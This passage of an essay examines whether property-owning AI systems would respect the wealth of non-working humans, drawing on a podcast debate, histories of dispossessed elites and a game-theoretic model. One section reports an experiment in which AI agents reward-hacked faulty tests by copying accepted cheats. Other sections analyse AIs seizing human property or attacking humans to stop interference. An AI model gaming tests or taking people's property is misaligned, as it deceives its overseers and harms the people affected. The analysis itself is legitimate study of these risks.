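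The calculation assumes that an extra unit of wealth is worth the same to the taker however rich it already is. A more cautious owner would be deterred by a smaller risk to its own property.

None of this shows that *q* would be above zero. An AI that robs humans might be no more likely to lose its own property later. Other owners learn something from a taking only if they didn't already expect it. If every AI already believed that the others respected only the property of useful owners, taking from useless ones wouldn't alarm any of them.

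### Who would expect to be next

Filan's main objection on AXRP was that AI systems could take property only from owners who produced nothing, and reassure everyone else that they had nothing to worry about. People respect property partly because doing so encourages work and investment, and that reason would not apply to legacy humans, who would do no useful work.

Assadi replied with an example of three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. The A systems might work for years and accumulate property, but better models would eventually make them obsolete. Like the humans, they would then have wealth but no labor anyone would buy. An A system that foresaw this would not want a rule that let others take property from the useless. Neither would B systems, nor C systems if progress continued. He added, more tentatively, that AI systems might want to retire as people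 do.

This is the best part of Assadi's case, because it gives productive owners a selfish reason to protect unproductive ones. But it works only if old AI systems still exist when they become obsolete, own property in their own right, and care about keeping it. An AI that owned steel furnaces might be happy for a better successor to take them over if it cared only about making steel as cheaply as possible, or if it regarded later versions as itself.

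AI systems might also avoid obsolescence by upgrading. When Assadi suggested that humans could do the same, Filan replied that engineers could design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains evolved without being designed for it. Even if humans could upgrade, that wouldn't help legacy humans.

Filan then considered AI systems that could never become obsolete because they had reached the physical limits of efficiency. Assadi answered that changes in fashion or social life might still make them less useful, just as a company that was good at making one children's bracelet might do badly when the fad changed. That is possible, but it is a weak reason for the most capable AI systems to fear for their property, because they could probably learn to do whatever became useful instead.

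Even if the best AI systems did not fear losing their own property, they might still need the work of weaker systems that did. Filan imagined an economy in which these permanent leaders did 60% of the work, weaker AI systems did 40% and humans did none. If the leaders took the humans' property, the weaker systems might strike or refuse to work for the same wages. Suppose the weaker systems earned 40% of all income and demanded a 3% raise. This would cost the leaders 1.2% of all income, more than they would gain by taking a human share of 1%. If the human share were 30%, the weaker systems would have to demand a raise of more than 75% to make taking it unprofitable.

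Filan suggested that instead of paying the weaker AI systems, the leaders could kill them and run copies of themselves on the seized computers. Human conquerors can't turn the people they conquer into copies of themselves, so conquest could be more tempting for AI systems than for people. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AI systems that expected an attack could threaten to blow up their own data centre and leave nothing worth taking. Assadi also argued that small, cheap models might be the best choice for simple and repetitive jobs, in which case the leaders would have to build more small models after killing the existing ones.

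Filan thought that people would protect valuable computers better, and he and Assadi agreed that this was an open question. The second reply is sounder, but it shows only that the leaders would need small models, which wouldn't have to own anything. If the leaders could build replacements that didn't ask for wages, a strike would have little effect. The leaders could also offer the weaker AI systems part of the human property. A weak AI that expected to become obsolete in a century might still accept the offer, particularly if it thought the others would accept it anyway.

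### Ants, an ice cream seller and pigs

If AI systems are far more capable than humans, comparisons with human groups such as Alaskans may be the wrong ones. People don't negotiate with ants before building on an anthill. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that the main obstacle is communication, and disputes the usual explanation that humans are strong enough to take whatever ants have. Assadi takes up this argument. Ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if people could explain the job and offer to pay for it. Humans and AI systems, however, can already talk to each other.

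This is a good answer to the claim that the strong never trade with the weak, but it is a weaker argument for including legacy humans, who have no work to offer. Because they can talk, they could understand and follow a convention, which ants can't do, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to include them in it.

On AXRP, Filan argued that AI systems might develop ways of coordinating that humans couldn't understand, just as ants can't understand wages. Humans have language and trade, which other animals lack or have only in simple forms, and it would be a strange coincidence if no further advances of that size were possible. For example, before going into business with someone, an AI might accurately simulate them in a thousand situations to see whether they would commit fraud. This would be much easier with another AI or an upload than with a biological human.

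Assadi answers by comparing Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon still doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi thinks people who start in the same property system can keep using the parts they understand while others use more complicated parts. He also argues that if there are several further steps, many AI systems will miss some of them and will have the same reason as humans to worry about being excluded.

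The comparison shows that a large gap in sophistication need not lead to robbery. But the ice cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon doesn't control, and his stock is worth almost nothing to Amazon. If Amazon ran the courts and the beach was a good site for a warehouse, he would be less secure. Assadi's second answer also depends on how many steps remain. As Filan noted, it works if AI systems always expect another step that they might miss. If only one step were left, the systems that had taken it would have nothing more to fear.

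Filan's example of pigs is a more direct test of the idea that the strong will respect the weak to set a good precedent. Pigs can't understand shares, but they can in some sense understand not wanting to die. Humans still kill pigs, even though they might build AI systems more powerful than themselves and so, by Assadi's reasoning, should spare pigs in the hope that those systems will then spare humans.

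Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how AI systems might treat them, while AI systems will know that better ones are coming. He added that pigs don't take part in a convention against killing and sometimes kill people. Filan countered that the argument never required the weakest party to reciprocate, only that the strong fear someone stronger. He also said that vegetarians seem to be more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but are still a minority. So even among people who have thought about the precedent, most eat meat. Assadi said that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again.

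Killing a pig, however, doesn't break a rule that anyone relies on to protect their own property, while cancelling a billion share certificates held by legacy humans would. The pig example counts against the idea that powerful beings will create protections for weaker ones as a precedent, but Assadi needs only the more modest claim that they would hesitate to abolish protections that already exist. Even so, people have treated other animals as outside the rules for thousands of years without coming to fear for their own houses, so a line between "us" and "them" can evidently be stable.

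### How one breach could lead to others

One seizure of human property might make another more likely. In the AXRP interview, Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of expropriating some humans, and that once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one AI would expropriate humans would reach 50% with 139 AI systems and 99% with about a thousand. Assadi agreed that there could be a chain reaction and found this somewhat concerning.

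The precedent argument depends on the risk that one taking would lead to others, since owners need not fear a taking that has no further consequences. But the same risk makes the convention of respecting human property fragile. Suppose that humans held 1% of all property, which AI owners could divide among themselves, and that the first attempt to take part of it would raise every owner's risk of ruin by two percentage points. That attempt would be a bad bet. If somebody made it anyway, most of the danger would already exist, and a further taking might add only 0.1 points. Even AI systems that had respected human property for good reasons would then have good reason to take what was left before others did.

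Assadi thinks that AI systems might police one another to prevent the taking of human property, as he believes the United States should have policed settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States could hardly have policed its own president, Andrew Jackson, who favoured the settlers. A similar problem would arise if the most powerful AI systems were the ones taking human property.

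Even against a weaker thief, each owner would prefer to leave policing to the others. Suppose a thousand equally wealthy AIs would each lose 0.1% of their wealth if a theft from humans went unpunished, and punishing it would cost one of them 5% of its wealth. Their combined loss would equal one AI's entire fortune, 20 times the cost of punishing the thief, so as a group they should pay. Yet none of them would do it alone. They would need an agreement to share the cost and some way to enforce it. An existing police force would provide both, which is a better reason for hope than any single AI's fear of being robbed next, though there would also be reason to worry about who controlled that force.

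Friedman's remarks about small extortion apply here. If AI owners resisted even the first small theft from humans, other thieves would have little reason to try. But if they let a few small thefts pass because the victims were only humans, it would be hard to tell which thefts they would resist.

### An experiment with cheating agents

The precedent argument assumes that an AI that saw another one break the rules would take it as a warning, but it could also take it as permission. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) provides some evidence on this from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade them to bypass the tests or write special code for particular test inputs. An agent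 could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In another, agents worked in teams and could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that had passed the tests and was labelled "accepted", 94% cheated. When the file contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Vaid also gave some agents a cheat and varied only its label in the file. They copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected" or had no label, although most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected".

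Several results suggest that the agents treated acceptance as permission. In their written reasoning, they often gave acceptance as their reason for copying. Some cheated without seeing a cheat. When agents working alone read a sentence explaining that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model, on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed. The model measured 0.49 after seeing the accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels.

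Punishment reduced copying less than the precedent argument would suggest. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. If AI owners responded to a theft in a similar way, punishing the first thief would deter some of the others but not most.

But these agents cheated on a task and took nothing from anybody. They owned nothing, so they had no reason to fear becoming the next victim, which is the fear Assadi relies on. A cheat also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid notes that this may explain some of the copying, since most agents copied rejected cheats too. AI owners in a rich economy would have many honest ways to make money. A closer test would give agents their own savings, let one of them seize a weaker agent's account, and record whether the others copied it, defended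 the victim or moved their savings elsewhere.

The experiments still weaken the second premise of the precedent argument. The agents in them mostly seemed to consider what they could now get away with, so it isn't safe to assume that AI systems will consider what a breach means for them. AI systems might differ in how they react, but a chain reaction could start if enough of them treated the first taking as permission.

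Vaid also tested how far cheating could spread, using networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. A breach can therefore spread quickly without lasting damage to the convention, at least when the agents get a fresh start, though a fresh start would not return stolen land to its owners.

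Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat and to 2 with two warnings. Once the cheat was labeled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. If AI owners behaved similarly, those who wanted to protect human property would have to object to the first taking before a court, a registry or a large group of owners had accepted it.

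The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid mentions, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be unwise to rely on one company's models always behaving this way. Still, the Opus 5.5 result shows that an AI can keep to a rule after seeing others benefit from breaking it, even when it has no property of its own to lose.

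## What happened to past owners who lost their power

Experiments on today's AI agents last hours or days, but legacy humans would need their property for decades, a span over which historians can follow past owners. Many groups still had wealth when they lost the power to defend it. Oliver Habryka's objection, that property has not historically survived changes as large as the one AI may bring, is a claim about such groups. The outcomes range from British landlords' titled heirs mostly staying rich to the Aboriginal Tasmanians losing an entire island.

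### Britain's landed aristocracy

In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Cannadine's history of their decline. The London Review of Books' review, *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, calls them the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe at the time. Over the next century Parliament, which they had once dominated, gave the vote to people without land and raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 8% in 1894 to 40% soon after the First World War and 80% by 1950. The peers put up little resistance. The House of Lords rejected the budget of 1909, but gave way after two elections and lost its power to block taxes.

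Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* measures the aristocrats' losses from probate records, which give the value of what people owned when they died. It covers 3,074 hereditary peers, who left an average of £11.9 million in 2018 prices. Even in the worst year, 1971, the average was £1.45 million. The decline began with peers who inherited their titles after about 1922 and roughly matched that of rich people in general. The share of the country's wealth held by the richest 1% of Britons fell from about 70% at the start of the twentieth century to less than 20% in the early 1980s.

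*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious losses later, from the Second World War, because the wealth of newly titled businessmen had hidden the decline of older families. It also finds that peers' fortunes recovered from the 1980s, returning to Victorian levels in purchasing power but not relative to the rest of the economy. Legacy humans could likewise live well on a shrinking share of a much larger economy.

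Millidge, whose case for leakage draws on this history, points out that the aristocracy declined within one or two centuries, often peacefully, although it too had begun with control of the government. Millidge argues that this happened partly because landowners failed to move their money into new industries. The probate records don't fit that explanation very well. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value from the late nineteenth century to the early twentieth, yet Bond and Morton found no link between its price and peers' wealth, which suggests that many peers already owned other assets. Land could also be a good investment. The economic historian Sidney Pollard pointed out that the growth of cities enriched many landlords, including some of the noblest families.

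Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about how many heirs had kept a rentier's income. One replied that the descendants of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example proves the opposite. Others answered that people notice the families who survived and forget the French, Ottoman and Qing courts. One commenter calculated that if 1% of Europeans lived on land rents in the eighteenth century, and only a tenth of that share still did, Britain would now have 68,000 such people. It has about 1,500 titled nobles, and the commenter doubted that most of them live on land rents.

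The two sides were counting different people. A British title normally passes to one heir at a time, and the estate often went with it, so probate records for peers miss the younger children and the families whose titles died out. The records also leave out land held in family settlements and trusts, so the remaining peers were probably richer than these records show. For legacy humans, the number of descendants who could live on the family's property matters more than the eldest son's wealth. A fortune can last for centuries while most of the founder's descendants have to work for a living, but legacy humans would not be able to get jobs.

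The aristocrats' main protection may have been that they were hard to target without also targeting other owners. Inheritance tax applied equally to a duke's estate and a brewer's, so raising it for dukes meant raising it for brewers too.

### Japan's samurai

Japan's samurai depended on hereditary stipends from the state. They made up about 5% of the population and ruled the country as a military class until the revolution of 1868. Within a few years the new government raised a conscript army, so it no longer needed them as soldiers. In 1876 it banned them from carrying swords and made them exchange their stipends for government bonds.

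Basco and Tang report in *The Samurai Bond* that payments to samurai had been taking a quarter to a third of government spending. The exchange was hardest on the rich, because interest on the new bonds replaced nearly all of the smallest stipends but only a quarter of the largest. The government's annual bill fell from 34.6 million yen before the revolution to 12.8 million, a cut of 63%. The government paid what it now owed and had redeemed all the bonds by 1906, but high inflation in the first few years reduced what the interest could buy.

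Some samurai rioted, and in 1877 a large group in the south-west rebelled. The conscript army defeated them in a war that cost about 42 million yen, roughly what the government saved on stipends in two years. That was a low price for ending a permanent claim on up to a third of the budget.

Investment does not seem to have suffered. A new law let banks count the bonds as part of their capital, and the number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. In 1879, samurai and nobles supplied 76% of these banks' capital. Basco and Tang compared 38 prefectures between 1874 and 1940. They found that prefectures whose samurai had received more bonds shifted faster from farming to services where there were railways, but that the bonds made little difference to growth overall. This comparison would miss a loss of confidence that affected all of Japan equally, but the country was industrialising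 rapidly, so any such loss can't have been severe.

Merchants might have been more alarmed if the government had simply stopped paying. The bonds also gave the samurai a reason to want the new state to survive, since a bankrupt government would not have paid the interest. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, a study of Japan's old elites, adds that the revolution had left them too weak to bargain, and that uncertainty made them willing to accept a loss so long as others in their position were treated worse. Many of the new leaders were also samurai, as *The Importance of Entrepreneurship in Japan's Late Nineteenth Century Meiji Industrial Transformation* notes, and would have known the people whose income they were cutting.

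If the AIs running an economy treated human owners as Japan treated the samurai, they would buy the owners out at a discount and then pay what they had promised. But many samurai also found work as officials, teachers, police officers and bankers, so they did not have to live on the bonds alone.

### India's princes

India's princes lost constitutionally guaranteed payments that cost the state very little. India had 562 princely states at independence in 1947, covering 48% of its area. The new government persuaded the more important rulers to give up their states in return for annual payments called privy purses. *Die Streichung der Fürstenabfindungen* (Vollmer 1975) puts the total at 58 million rupees a year, with 2.6 million going to the Maharaja of Mysore and 2,400 to the Raja of Dharkoti. Article 291 of the 1950 constitution made the purses tax-free and charged them to the government's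 main fund. According to Harvard's Geographic Insights, this was meant to give the former rulers confidence.

By 1970 the central government was spending roughly 55 billion rupees a year, and the purses came to about 0.1% of that. The same sum had been more than 1% of the budget in 1950, so the purses had become about ten times easier to afford by the time the government cancelled them. One member of the upper house of parliament defended them as only 0.01% of the budget (Rajya Sabha, 1968), but that can't be right, because it would imply a budget of 580 billion rupees, more than the whole Indian economy produced in a year.

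The campaign against the princes' purses began in 1967 on the left of the governing Congress party. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi took it up while competing with the party's conservatives. At first, compensation seemed likely. A resolution before the Lok Sabha (1969), the lower house, proposed a lump sum of up to seven years' payments, which would have cost less than 1% of one year's budget. In February 1970 the government told the Rajya Sabha (1970) that it was studying transitional arrangements. But most of the princes' association refused to discuss any change.

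In September 1970 the lower house voted to abolish the purses by 331 to 154. The upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, one vote short of the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. Within hours the cabinet asked the president to withdraw recognition from every prince, which would end the payments without an amendment, and he agreed. Five princes sued. In December, nine of the eleven judges who heard the case held that the purses were property, and the Supreme Court ordered the government to keep paying.

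The court's protection lasted a year. Gandhi called an election and won a large majority. During the campaign her party kept quiet about the purses, because in many places it needed the local prince's support. In December 1971 parliament amended the constitution, by 381 votes to 6 in one house and 167 to 7 in the other, and the princes got no compensation. The stated purpose of *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (Parliament of India, 1971) was to "extinguish all rights, liabilities and obligations" connected with the purses. Vollmer found hardly any public protest.

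The retention argument starts from the low cost of honouring human claims, but in India the low cost did not protect the princes. The politicians who abolished their purses were not mainly after the money. They gained votes and a reputation for fighting inequality, which would have been worth as much to them if the purses had been half the size. The government said the princes' payments and privileges were "unrelated to any current functions and social purpose", and one could say the same of dividends paid to legacy humans. Comparing the value of property with the drawbacks of stealing it leaves out anything else the takers might gain.

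Opponents of the bill warned about the precedent, asking who would trust a state that broke such a promise. They had some reason to worry, because the government had already nationalised the largest banks and, shortly before the final vote, parliament had passed two other amendments that weakened the protection of rights, including property. In 1978 it removed property from the list of fundamental rights. Other owners therefore ended up with weaker legal protection, but too few of them had defended the princes to make a difference.

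The princes kept their palaces, jewels and investments but lost an income that depended on a promise. Ankit (2022), in *‘The Indian Maharaja under check…’*, links the episode to a change of generation, and by 1971 the leaders who had made the promise were dead. The promise had lasted 21 years, a span that Hanson's ems would experience in about eight days.

### Russia under War Communism

The Bolsheviks took property from people whose work they needed. Between 1918 and 1921, under the policy later called War Communism, they nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade and sent armed detachments to requisition peasants' grain. Assadi cites the aftermath as his main evidence that expropriation ruins those who carry it out. On AXRP he said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost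 60% of their people.

These figures are close to the usual historical estimates, although the fall of 80% applies only to large-scale industry. But expropriation was only one of the causes. Output would have fallen a long way even without it, because Russia had just lost a world war and was fighting a civil war under a foreign blockade, with some of its main sources of coal and grain often in enemy hands.

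The peasants' response is better evidence for Assadi's view. Because officials would take whatever a household did not eat, peasants planted less and hid what they had. In 1920 and 1921 they rebelled, as did the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base. Drought and requisitioning caused a famine that killed about five million people. In March 1921 Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax and let peasants sell the rest of their crop. Farming and industry were back near their pre-war levels within about six years.

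The same government had also taken property from people who produced little. In November 1917 it abolished the landlords' ownership of their estates, and the peasants who already farmed the land divided it among themselves. A few months later it cancelled the tsarist government's bonds, many of which belonged to French savers. Foreign lenders then refused to lend to Russia, but the peasants could still grow crops without landlords or bondholders. Lenin backed down in 1921 and restored the peasants' right to sell grain, but he did not return the estates or pay the bondholders.

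Filan suggested that AI systems might take property only from people who are not useful. The Soviet government came close to doing this in 1921, after trying and failing to take everyone's property. Humans in an economy run by AI would be in the position of the landlords and bondholders, whose property was taken.

The peasants had gladly helped to take the landlords' property. Within about a year the state was taking the peasants' grain, and a decade later it took their land as well. One seizure did lead to others, as the precedent argument predicts, but the prospect of being next did not lead the peasants to defend the landlords.

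Those who seized the property also did not foresee how much doing so would hurt them. Assadi quotes Trotsky recalling that Lenin expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within half a year. The prospect of harm deters a government only if it expects that harm, and a government convinced of its own theory may not.

### The Cherokee

Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee from the south-eastern United States was irrational for the people who took their land. In his account, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to help Native Americans adopt modern farming methods, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest without harm. The Cherokee adopted these methods, but Andrew Jackson broke the agreement out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off their land. Assadi thinks other tribes then had no reason to trust American promises,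 which made the later wars longer and more expensive.

Assadi is right that the Cherokee were productive. By the late 1820s they had farms, mills, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some ran plantations with enslaved workers. But he makes Jefferson's policy sound safer for them than it was. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native title to land within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it. On AXRP, Assadi himself called the plan a "semi-coerced sale" and said he was not an expert on the period.

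The Cherokee lost their land quickly once the taking began. Congress narrowly passed a removal law in 1830, a year after prospectors found gold on Cherokee land. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did nothing to enforce it. The state had already begun to survey the land, and gave it away to its white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty that sold all the nation's land east of the Mississippi, around seven million acres, for $5 million. This was about 70 cents an acre, when the federal minimum price for public land was $1.25. Most Cherokee rejected the treaty, but the Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up some 16,000 people and sent them west, and about 4,000 died.

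Whether this was irrational depends on whose interests count. Removal was expensive for the country. The Seminole of Florida refused to leave, and the war that followed lasted from 1835 to 1842, cost at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. (It began before the Cherokee treaty was in force, so it shows the harm done by removing people, not by breaking faith with the Cherokee.) But a Georgia family that won a farm in the lottery did very well, and so did the politicians who arranged it. The losses fell on taxpayers elsewhere and soldiers in later wars. A few AI systems could likewise gain by taking human property even if AI owners as a group lost by it.

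White landowners in other states had no reason to fear for their own farms. The racial division between people with secure property and people without it was easy to see and lasted for generations. A similar division between AI systems and unmodified humans might last as long.

In the treaty of 1835, the United States promised the Cherokee that their new land would never become part of a state without their consent, but it became part of Oklahoma in 1907.

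### Tasmania

Assadi's closest example of newcomers gaining by taking everything from the existing owners is the British colonisation of Tasmania. In his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the Tasmanians had no government that could negotiate. The colonists killed most of them in a brief war and moved the rest to a penal colony, where they died out.

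Several parts of this account need correcting. The exiles were sent to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast, where the colonial government ran a settlement for them, not to Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, as Assadi said on AXRP. Negotiation was also possible. During the war of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830 the governor sent over 2,000 men across Tasmania to drive them out, but the men captured only two people. George Augustus Robinson, whom the governor employed as a go-between, then persuaded most of the survivors to leave, largely by talking, although he used force with some of the last groups. In 1846 exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it.

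About 200 people went into exile there, and by 1847 only 47 were left. Disease killed most of the others. The colonists had the whole island. Taking it had involved deaths on the frontier and the cost of the campaign, but their own land titles were no less secure afterwards. They had never shared a property system with the people they dispossessed, so nobody in the colonists' system had lost property.

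Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct". He accepts that one small group descends from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, but says genetic evidence does not support many other claims of Aboriginal descent. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanian community rejects the claim that its people died out. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Official recognition in Australia usually depends on descent, identifying as Aboriginal and acceptance by the community, not on a set fraction of Aboriginal ancestry.

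As long as officials believed that the Aboriginal Tasmanians had died out, they thought there was nobody left to owe land or compensation to. In 1995 the state parliament returned twelve sites to the Aboriginal community, including Oyster Cove, where the last exiles from Flinders Island had lived. The sites made up a tiny fraction of Tasmania. Legacy humans could face a similar problem if courts had to decide whether their uploaded or heavily altered descendants counted as heirs who could still make a claim.

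### The six cases compared

| Owners | Did they share a legal system with the takers? | Did the takers need their work? | Size of the claim | Political standing | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aristocrats | Yes | Not as landlords | Four fifths of the land | Strong, then slowly declining | Large fortunes, but a much smaller share |
| Samurai | Yes | Less and less | A quarter to a third of state spending | Weak, though fellow samurai ruled | Bonds that replaced between a quarter and nearly all of their income |
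| Indian princes | Yes, with a constitutional guarantee | No | About 0.1% of central spending | Weak nationally, stronger locally | Their private property, but not the purses |
| Russian peasants and factory owners | Yes, until the takers rewrote the law | Yes, especially the peasants' | Most of the economy | Almost none, except through revolt | Peasants regained the right to sell grain; most large factories stayed with the state |
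| Cherokee | Partly: treaties and a court, but no vote | No, settlers could farm the land | About seven million acres | Almost none | $5 million and land in the west |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No | No | The whole island | None | Almost nothing |

The owners' political standing is the best guide to how much they kept. The British aristocrats lost their standing slowly and kept the most, while the samurai and the princes had given up their armies or their states before they lost their incomes. Being useful made less difference. The Soviet government had to retreat because nobody else could grow the peasants' grain, but usefulness did not protect the Cherokee, because settlers could replace them. AI systems could replace any human worker, so legacy humans would lack even the protection that the peasants had.

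The size of a claim is a poor guide to how its owners were treated. The group with the smallest claim of the six got no compensation, while the samurai, whose claim was far larger, received bonds. Others have less to gain from taking a small claim, but its owners may also have fewer allies and less power to cause trouble.

A shared legal system did not save the Indian princes or the Cherokee, even though both won in the highest court, but it did delay the Indian government and force it to win an election first. The worst outcome was in Tasmania, where the two sides shared no law. Assadi concludes that the danger would be greatest if a separate, very powerful society of AI systems suddenly confronted human society, and lower if many kinds of AI joined human institutions gradually. The cases fit this conclusion, but they suggest that sharing a legal system with AI would only partly protect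 humans.

Assadi would object that six cases chosen because the owners were dispossessed make history look worse than it was. On AXRP he pointed out that most conquerors did not take everything. The Spanish made Aztec royalty into nobles, and the British left many Indian princes on their thrones. According to one story, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. He is right that the strong do not always take all they can, but the conquerors in these examples wanted taxpayers or local rulers, and legacy humans would be neither.

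In some ways, the history of past owners looks too hopeful as a guide to how humans would fare in an economy run by AI. Aristocrats could become company directors and samurai could become bankers, but unmodified humans could not do the work of the machine economy. Human governments also needed soldiers and officials to seize property, and some of these people might have refused to take it from neighbours or relatives. AI systems might have no such ties to the people whose property they took.

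In other ways AI systems might behave better. They might have no use for the votes that Indian politicians won by attacking the princes, or for the racial ideology behind the Cherokee removal. They might also predict the results of a seizure more accurately than Lenin did. Better prediction would protect humans if seizing their property was dangerous for the takers, but it would also make AI systems better than any human government at finding out if it was not.

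## Law and politics when AI systems own property and hold political weight

India's parliament lawfully abolished the princes' privy purses by passing a constitutional amendment with a huge majority. Legacy humans could lose their property just as lawfully if they no longer had much say in the legislature. Today, AI systems cannot vote or own anything, and the law treats them as the property of the companies that build them. Several writers think humans would be safer if AI systems could own property.

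### A game in which both sides attack

A company may legally delete its AI, retrain it or keep everything it earns, and the courts will help the company if anyone interferes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this arrangement would push humans and capable AI systems towards war. They would give AI systems the same basic rights as corporations to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm.

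Their model is a game between humans and AI systems with different goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely, while the AI systems attack by permanently stopping humans from interfering with them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
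| AI systems leave humans alone | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other side stays peaceful, it brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. The numbers are invented, but the result depends only on how they rank.

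A right not to be deleted would be an unreliable remedy. Suppose humans went on exploiting AI systems but treated them less badly. For peace to hold, the AI systems would need more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting, and humans would need more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI systems alone. A total of 5,000 could be divided into 1,500 for the AI systems and 3,500 for humans, but no division of 3,999 would work because the two sides together need more than 4,000.

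Contracts are more promising because trade creates new value. Humans might supply computing time, for example, and receive vaccines in return. Courts can enforce small sales like these, though they could not enforce a promise not to wipe out the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. An attacker would lose all future sales. In the model, each sale is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a surprise attack would have brought.

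Even then, peace is possible but not certain. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The total also gives a sale in the distant future the same weight as one today. If each sale is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which is above 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. With one sale a day, the two sides could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with one sale a year the limit would be 0.06% a year.

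A more serious problem for legacy humans is that the model requires AI systems to want something from them. Salib and Goldstein accept that once human work is worthless, AI systems would do best to seize what humans have. Trade in land or computers would delay this only until the AI systems had bought what they wanted. The model also requires that nobody knows when the last sale will be. On the last day, an AI would be choosing between payoffs of 3 and 5,000 and would have reason to attack, so humans would have reason to attack the day before. Everyone could roughly estimate when that day would come by watching people's skills go out of date.

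Human work might stay valuable for longer than people expect. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything. It might still pay people to look after its servers, because computing used to steer a repair robot couldn't be used to find primes. The argument holds only if the AI is short of something humans don't use, such as chips. If it is short of energy, which humans also need, it does better to let them "starve in the dark" than to employ them.

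Assadi's proposal depends entirely on the precedent argument, that AI owners would respect human property to protect their own. It therefore doesn't require AI systems to want anything from humans, which makes it the relevant version for people who live only on rent.

### Who would build an AI it did not own

Assadi claims that AI property rights would also reward alignment, the work of making an AI want what its developers intend. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover the cost of training it only by building one that wanted to pay the company back. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the differences between human and AI goals as given.

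On AXRP, Assadi compared owning dangerous AI systems to farming tigers, where the farmer keeps the profit but all the neighbours share the danger. He took the comparison from a debate in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831. Some members in that debate called for abolition on grounds of safety. If AI systems had property rights, a company that built a badly aligned AI would at least lose the AI's wages. But the Virginia debate is a discouraging precedent, because the legislature kept slavery and tightened controls on Black people.

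Filan answered that a company able to make an AI give up its wages willingly could presumably make it do anything else, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that the first AI systems might be easy to align, but that values would drift over many generations. By then, humans would need a legal system that protected them from AI systems that no longer cared about them. This is a reasonable answer, but the incentive he describes rewards loyalty to the company, and an AI that willingly paid its maker might still be willing to take other people's property.

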